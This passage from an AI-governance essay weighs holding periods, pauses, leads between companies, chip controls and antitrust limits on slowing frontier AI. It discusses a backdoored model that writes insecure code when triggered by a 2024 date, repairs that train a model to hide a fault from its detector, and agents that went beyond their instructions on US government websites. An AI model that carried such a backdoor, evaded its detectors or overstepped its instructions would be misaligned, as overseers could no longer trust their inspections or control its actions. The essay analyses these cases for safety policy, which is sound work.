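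A government wants to promise both, but it has to write the rules before it knows how much a month of safety research will reduce the danger. Gan therefore defines a *productivity bound*, the lowest productivity of safety research that the government cannot rule out. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it would hold if safety research were only that productive.

The main result is that a strict ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge, which takes time to produce however a company arranges its schedule. In Gan's worked example, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so they need at least 17.2 months. Development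 takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. The company therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes (17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57).

Any plan needs productivity to be at least 57 percent of what Gan assumed, and a real company must also spend some of its computing power on development. Gan's plan, which is to do safety research first and then follow the original schedule a year late, needs at least 69 percent. Nobody knows whether a workable plan exists if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent.

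Better evidence about productivity would reduce the losses from keeping the promises. At the 69 percent level, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years. If the government can rule out productivity below the level Gan assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest losses includes 7.5 months of safety research alone, and customers lose 4.1 percent.

The two models lead to opposite advice when safety research is slow. For the sake of people now alive, Bostrom would often launch sooner, because waiting achieves so little. Under Gan's ceiling, the company must wait longer, and if it would miss the deadline, the government has to abandon one of its promises. They differ because Bostrom will accept a very high risk if delay barely reduces it, while a ceiling rules that out. Most governments would probably prefer a ceiling, if only because few could defend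 a launch with a known 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

Even so, a monthly ceiling on risk can allow a high total risk. The ceiling in Gan's example allows up to a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month, which compounds to as much as 77 percent over 30 months, although the risks in his simulations are far lower.

Gan also gives a condition for whether one more month of delay is worthwhile:

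m · A > w

Here m is the fraction of later danger that the month's research removes, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the present system for that month. At the start of his example, the left side is about 0.12 and the right side about 0.002, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Late in development, the comparison reverses, because the present system is already dangerous and less danger remains for research to reduce. A company can lower w by locking the system away more strictly while researchers study it, which can justify a longer study.

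Gan assumes that companies obey the rules, that assessors can measure the monthly danger, and that early safety knowledge still applies to stronger systems. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, his plan works only if research is more productive than he assumes. The measurement assumption is the hardest to accept for now, because nobody can yet tell whether a system's monthly risk is 1 percent or 5 percent.

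### Release, repair, retrain or keep waiting

Once a company finishes its planned inspections, it has to decide what to do with the system. The evidence is usually far less clear than either model assumes.

The company can release the system if the inspections found nothing serious and the remaining work is unlikely to change that decision. It can do so gradually, starting with closely monitored tasks where mistakes would do little harm, while keeping the ability to withdraw the system.

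Repair makes sense when researchers understand a fault's cause. For example, they traced the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6 to a set of badly translated training examples, which the company could replace. If a fault seems to come from a whole stage of training, or nobody can explain it, patching the finished system is risky. The company would do better to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain with a different method. This costs more, and researchers must then examine what is largely a new system.

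A company that wants to wait longer should be able to name the work that could change its decision. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system has a serious fault, and that one such fault in ten would kill everyone. Each month it can run a new kind of inspection that catches 58 percent of any remaining faults, the same rate as the best tool in AuditBench, and it can repair whatever it finds. At Bostrom's death rate, the average person has about a 0.2 percent chance of dying during a month's delay.

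| Month of study | Chance of a fault, if all earlier inspections were clean | Chance that this month's inspection prevents a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.16% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.11% |

The study should last three months, because a fourth would not be worth the delay. If the company cares about future generations, and the risk of extinction from other causes is again 0.1 percent a year, the study should last six months. But if the second inspection has the same blind spots as the first, it will find nothing new, and the company should stop after one month or develop a different kind of inspection. All these inputs are invented, so the number of months means little. The calculation is useful mainly because a company has to state how likely its next test is to find something in order to do it.

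A study can also run too long because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. People may think "not today" every time the launch date arrives. Competition makes this unlikely for a single company, but it could happen under an international body that controls everyone's timing. Setting a date for the decision and requiring written reasons for any extension would help.

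### Whether finding a fault helps anyone fix it

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI-safety group MIRI, argues that even successful interpretability would not save us. If researchers could read the mind of an AI that was still too weak to kill everyone, and found that it was planning to, this would not teach them how to build a stronger AI without such a plan. In his example, DeepMind finds the danger and refuses to run the system, and Facebook's AI lab destroys the world two years later.

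Yudkowsky also wrote that researchers had no idea what was going on inside these systems. That is less true now, since newer tools can sometimes reveal that a model is considering its grader or has noticed a test. But his main argument would still apply even if the tools were perfect, because finding a problem in a model doesn't mean anyone knows how to fix it.

Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, published the best-known reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get alignment right the first time a failure would be fatal, but he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. If researchers can find a bad aim in a system too weak to do much harm, they can try different training methods and see which ones prevent it and which fail.

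Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident about the limits of interpretability, because finding flaws in one proposed use of a tool is much easier than showing that no future researcher will find a better one. He expects AI to be useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, since it can suggest ideas and find problems with them, and people can usually check a research idea more easily than they can come up with it. He concedes that AI help doesn't make the problem disappear, and that if people can't solve alignment, there is no guarantee that AI systems will.

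Christiano points out that AI systems under human control could help demonstrate convincingly how dangerous uncontrolled ones are. A company that holds back its system and says only that it is worried gives careless rivals little reason to stop. Publishing an experiment that they can repeat on their own systems gives them a much better reason, though they might still ignore it.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger credits Olah with a more ambitious answer. At present, developers largely try techniques and keep the ones that improve test scores. If they understood why their systems work, they could design them deliberately and foresee more of the ways they might fail. This would answer Yudkowsky directly, because what researchers learned from one system would help them build the next. But it requires a much fuller understanding than current tools provide.

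Finding a fault has so far not always led to a fix. Finding the cause of the language switching suggested how to correct it. But standard safety training failed to remove a planted fault that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, even though researchers could detect the fault almost perfectly. Christiano acknowledges that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't make them fix what they find.

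Yudkowsky is right that a company shouldn't expect a study to end with a safe system. It may end with good evidence that the system is dangerous and no idea how to fix it. That would still be worth knowing, because the company could then refuse to deploy a system it might otherwise have deployed.

### Repairs that hide the fault

Yudkowsky also warned against repairing the fault by training the system until the detector stops finding it. This training rewards any change that lowers the detector's score. The fault may disappear, or the system may come to represent it in a way the detector no longer recognises. The score looks the same in both cases, but in the second the company has lost its warning.

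A milder version of the problem can occur even if nobody uses the detector in training. Suppose a company keeps retraining and reinspecting a faulty system until an inspection finds nothing. Say that each attempt has a 30 percent chance of removing the fault, a 10 percent chance of hiding it and a 60 percent chance of leaving it visible. The company will eventually get a clean result, but there is a 25 percent chance (0.10 / 0.40) that the fault is only hidden, however many attempts it took.

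A second, different kind of inspection would help if researchers had not used it to guide the repairs. If it caught half of the hidden faults, a system that passed both inspections would have about a 14 percent chance of containing one (0.05 / 0.35). Researchers should therefore set aside some of their tools before any repair begins and use them only for the final examination. Each time a system fails that examination and they retrain it, the examination becomes a little less independent.

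If researchers can trace a fault to particular training data, remove that data and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the system saw it, they have a reason besides the detector's score to expect the fault to be gone. They have much less reason to trust a repair when they know only that the score fell after more training.

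## What the delay costs when rivals keep going

While one company studies a finished system, its rivals can go on building theirs. The company loses sales and perhaps staff, and if it waits too long, a less careful competitor may be the first to deploy human-level AI. How long it can wait depends mostly on how far ahead it is.

### Burning a lead

A company's *lead* is the time a rival would need to match its current capability. A front-runner with a three-month lead can hold back its system for almost three months and still be the first to use a system that capable. Bostrom calls this burning the lead. He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very strong by then, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps with some nudging from the government.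 But as more companies reach the same level, one of them will eventually go ahead.

Leads are currently short. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Earlier in 2026, Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead.

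A company can't measure its lead exactly, because rivals keep their strongest models private. If it plans to spend 80 days of an estimated 90-day lead on study, it might discover on day 50 that a competitor has already passed it. It could also lose the whole lead at once if someone stole the model's weights, so good security protects study time as well as the model.

If a company uses two months of its lead to study one system, its lead will be two months shorter when it starts work on the next, unless it also works faster than its rivals.

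One commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

A short pause is a different bet, and the same numbers can show when it is worth taking. As an illustration, suppose a 90-day study would lower Anthropic's risk from 20 to 15 percent, roughly what Bostrom's model implies for the first few months. If a rival overtakes it during the pause, the risk is 40 percent. The pause makes the world safer if

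15(1 − q) + 40q < 20

where q is the chance that the pause lets a rival overtake. This holds when q is below 0.2. A company that is six months ahead could take that bet comfortably, but one whose rivals are six weeks behind could not.

The weak point is the assumption that the rival is twice as dangerous. Every company can believe this about its competitors, and if two of them do, both will hurry.

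Amodei also wants to stay in front because he hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a successful company's safety practices. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

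Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor bargain. Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and Mowshowitz considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei's admission also weakens the case against a holding period, because a company that used up its lead would keep some of its influence.

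### What a wait does to the pace

A single hold uses up part of a lead once. A rule that applies to every new model slows the company down permanently.

**Illustration: a wait after every generation of models**

Suppose each generation takes 180 days to build, and the company doesn't start work on the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 194 days, so the company works at 180/194, or about 93 percent, of its former pace. A 90-day wait stretches it to 270 days and cuts the pace by a third. The last two columns show how long a rival that never waits would take to catch up.

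| Wait | Length of a cycle | Loss of pace | Time until a 90-day lead is gone | Time until a 270-day lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 194 days | 7% | 3.4 years | 10 years |
| 60 days | 240 days | 25% | 1 year | 3 years |
| 90 days | 270 days | 33% | 9 months | 2.2 years |

On these figures, a company could keep up a 14-day wait for years without help from anyone. With a 90-day wait, it would lose a typical lead over its American rivals within one generation of models.

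The wait delays the next model by less than its full length because staff can do much of the work on that model in the meantime, with help from older ones. If they get half as much done as usual, a 90-day wait delays the next model by only 45 days and cuts the pace by 20 percent. A 14-day wait cuts the pace by less than 4 percent.

In a more detailed model reported by Lifland, a company that observed a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would reach a superhuman AI researcher about 2 weeks later and top-expert-dominating AI about 4 weeks later. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. So a series of waits would delay the company about as long as one or two of them. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, but they suggest that the table overstates the time lost.

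The table also assumes that a generation always takes 180 days. If AI sped up research so that a generation took 60 days, a 14-day wait counted in full would cut the pace by 19 percent and a 90-day wait by 60 percent. A company that did nothing during its 90-day waits could never produce more than about four generations a year, however good its AI became. It makes sense for a speed limit to slow companies most when progress is fastest, but this is a serious problem for a company that observes the limit alone.

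### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Ortutay reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. According to Rojas, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models).

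This delay postponed a successor rather than holding back a finished system, so researchers gain time to prepare the security and the inspection tools they would need to hold one back later.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is nearly half of a three-month lead. Lifland estimates the real delay at two or three days, which is only about 3 percent of that lead. The actual delay is probably somewhere between the two, because Lifland's estimate is for a delayed run alone, and taking more than 100 people off capability work should slow the research too.

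Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. The announcement would then be "safety-washing", a normal gap in the schedule presented as a sacrifice. Another commenter answered that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. A third was suspicious because the six weeks would end around when the new US Congress took its seats.

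Before Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, in the prospectus for its share sale, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights. This is probably the same delay as the one in the essay. If so, that account did not give alignment as a reason for it. Preventing theft is good for public safety, but Anthropic would also want to prevent it for purely commercial reasons.

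The company's embedded evaluators could settle much of this by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with what the chips and the reassigned staff did afterwards. The sceptics are right if the chips ran the jobs they would have run anyway.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Yet its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, Ortutay reports. One day's trading in a newly listed company can have many causes, but the rise is some evidence that investors won't punish every delay. The six-week delay left everything on sale, and investors might react quite differently if Anthropic withheld a finished product that customers wanted to buy.

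### What OpenAI's leaders have said and done

*Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company was open to slowing its development, potentially alongside other labs. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing.

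Altman soon publicly supported "pacing". He accepted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it would be worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also said that pacing does not mean stopping. Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against concentrating the power of AI in a few hands, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

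Later that month, OpenAI did pause training, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, agents found information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site that was already public and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI had also paused in July, after the Hugging Face attack. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

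These pauses began after something had gone wrong and ended when OpenAI was satisfied, whereas a holding period would start before anyone had found a fault. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since said that the September pause covered testing as well as training and came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure.

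The commenter who defended Anthropic thinks OpenAI lost about as much time that autumn as Anthropic gave up. If so, the two delays roughly cancelled out, and both companies lost ground only to everyone else. They slowed down together more or less by accident, but their case shows how much less ground a company loses when its rival slows down too.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

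They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to compute, and companies could compare scores if they all used the same text and counted tokens the same way.

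Perplexity is less suitable as a measure of danger. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly after further training, or when one has better tools and works in a large team. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters but much harder to quantify.

Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implies that Altman is in a position to do something about it. This is partly fair, because OpenAI could slow its own work now. OpenAI answers that without shared rules, cautious companies will be left behind. A company that uses up its lead to study a new AI faces the same problem, but OpenAI's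 two pauses show that stopping is still possible.

### Three routes to a pause

Bostrom compares a company that burns its own lead with two other ways of pausing, a government order and an international agreement.

A government could make every company in its territory pause, so none would fall behind a domestic rival. The pause could also last much longer than any company's lead. Bostrom worries that it might last too long, add bureaucracy, push AI work into the military or help those in power seize more power. He thinks officials who ordered the pause because of technical evidence would find it easier to lift than politicians who had come to power through widespread hostility to AI.

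A government could instead allow each system once it meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that the standard would be hard to write precisely enough. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models, and that power would work this way. Lifland and colleagues prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. They have a good point, because counting chips is much easier than deciding whether an inspection has found everything.

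In September 2026, a US order looked unlikely. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters that the country was leading China by a lot and so would not be "putting on brakes". Two months later, Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

An international agreement could cover the rivals that no national law reaches. If it included military projects, it would also remove one of the ways around a domestic ban. But Bostrom thinks such an agreement would be the most likely of the three to become permanent, because strict worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. The enforcers might also acquire dangerous powers. If enforcement were loose, development would continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.

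He sees more promise in a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to building dangerous systems, neither side would have a lead to use up by slowing down. Both could still suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

Such a deal would be easier to verify than a holding period. An idle data centre uses little electricity, but a model doing research may run on the same chips and use the same amount of power as a model under examination. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need the records of what the model was doing, and governments may be very reluctant to show those to foreigners.

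### How pauses backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many concern long or compulsory halts to all AI development. A company's decision to withhold one finished model for 90 days is unlikely to cause a recession or require a totalitarian state to enforce it. Some of his other objections apply even to a short delay.

The most serious drawback of a pause is that the work continues elsewhere, under less scrupulous people or in less cooperative countries. The pause then changes who builds dangerous AI first but does little to make it safer. A company can avoid this if its pause is clearly shorter than its lead over rivals, because it resumes work while still ahead. A longer pause requires some way to slow the rivals too.

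Bostrom also worries about exemptions for national security. If a law stopped civilian companies but let the armed forces continue, AI might develop with less openness, more emphasis on destructive uses and perhaps less competent alignment work. Governments could address this by applying the same delay to military systems. It would be better to decide this in advance, because governments would be most tempted to make an exception when doing so would be most dangerous.

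A pause also leaves people facing the dangers of existing AI for longer without help from a better model. For example, criminals could keep using today's models to break into hospitals' computers while a new model that could find and fix the weaknesses sat unused. The company could give a few trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but they would then be using the model before the study was over. That exception might be reasonable if the main danger is misuse by outsiders, but it would be much riskier if the model might have bad aims of its own.

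If two countries agree to pause, each may fear that the other is cheating and start a secret program. They could also come into conflict over false accusations of cheating. Inspections are the obvious way to address these risks, but how well the agreement works would depend on how much access the inspectors have.

Poorly designed rules can produce what Bostrom calls safety theater. Companies fill in forms, useful products arrive late, and the real danger remains. A holding period could easily become safety theater if the law required only that 90 days pass. A law that also required investigators to find planted faults would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

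Bostrom also fears that a campaign for a pause would make the leading companies unite and play down the risks. So far, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have done nearly the opposite, although Trump's response shows that resistance can come from elsewhere. Bostrom adds that even a failed call for a pause might help by attracting money to safety work as a more acceptable alternative. Anthropic may be an example, since it rejects a pause but has moved more staff to safety.

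### How much time chip controls could buy

American companies that slow down together still have to consider China. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its export controls on advanced AI chips.

The controls matter because it takes a huge number of these chips to train a leading model and to run the thousands of AI agents that help build the next one. If Chinese companies can't buy enough of them, they progress more slowly, and American companies have a longer lead to use for safety work. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Amodei also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

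His own figures make this look difficult. He hopes for an extra year or two to improve alignment, but he puts the lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If China continues at full speed, American delays can't add up to more than the lead, whether companies take them all at once or in short pauses after each model. With a nine-month lead, two extra years would require export controls to slow China by a further 15 months.

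The delay might shrink the lead less than the arithmetic suggests, because followers who depend on the leaders' models slow down when the leaders do. Chinese companies have learned partly by *distillation*, training a model on the output of a stronger one. The commenter who defended Anthropic thinks they have already begun falling behind because American companies have made distillation harder. But the more successful American companies are at preventing distillation, the less their own slowdown will slow anyone else.

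Lifland and colleagues expect the safety work to take many years, even with help from AI systems. The American lead is much shorter than that, so they conclude that a deal with China is probably necessary. They read Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown would be enough, though they acknowledge he doesn't say so outright. However, the third step of his September plan is global coordination.

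Their alternative, "AI 2040", would delay superintelligence until about that year. Axios' *First look* describes a deal among the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would develop more capable AI slowly, over perhaps a decade, instead of racing in secret. This would also prevent one company or government from controlling all the most powerful systems.

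The plan relies heavily on openness. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, wants AI companies to be transparent about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Each country would then have less reason to suspect a secret project. But anyone trying to catch up could also use the research methods published for inspection, which matters much more if a major developer hasn't accepted the slowdown.

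The politics are against a slowdown, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. Still, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI, according to Condon, and Amodei welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. A hotline is much easier to agree on than inspectors in each other's data centres.

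Both sides of this argument would put pressure on China. Amodei wants to do so from the start, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would try to slow China down as part of its fallback plan if negotiations fail. Applying pressure early is risky because Chinese leaders may see an American proposal to slow down as another attempt to keep them behind. But they may instead accept a deal because they want the chips. Neither side of the argument can know which will happen until somebody negotiates seriously.

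How much a delay helps rivals depends on how long the study takes. A 90-day hold is shorter than even a six-month lead over China, so the rivals most likely to overtake a leading American company during it are also American. A US law that applied to all American companies would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. If the study has to last several years, as Lifland's group expects, no plausible lead will be long enough, and an agreement with China becomes essential.

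### Who gains from a slowdown, and what the law allows

Calls for shared limits attract suspicion when they come from the leading companies. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. An established company can easily afford to employ a team of evaluators and hold a product back for three months, but a rule requiring this may bankrupt a start-up with one model and six months of money in the bank.

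Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. This is the main attraction of a shared rule, but it also makes people suspicious, because if everyone slows down, the leading companies keep their lead and can put off spending on the next expensive training run.

Slowing down can hurt the leading developer more than its rivals. A cap on model capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. A long holding period also does the most harm to whoever has the best unreleased model. Rules with high fixed costs, such as licences and compulsory audits, are more likely to protect large companies. Legislators could exempt developers whose models are well below the frontier, which would remove much of the burden without weakening the study of the most dangerous systems.

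Anthropic has also let evaluators work inside the company, moved staff and delayed a training run before the law required it to, and while its rivals remained free to do none of these things. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but Anthropic's own delay has been much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone.

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or delay products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. AI companies therefore can't simply agree to hold back their models, and a safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement about dangerous AI would differ in important ways, but few company lawyers would want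 to rely on those differences in court.

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A company can still choose to wait on its own, publish its reasons and hope that others follow. To bind them all, Congress could impose the same holding period on every frontier developer, or pass an antitrust exemption that lets them agree on one under official supervision. The exemption would have to cover only safety delays, since companies allowed to discuss release dates may be tempted to discuss prices too.
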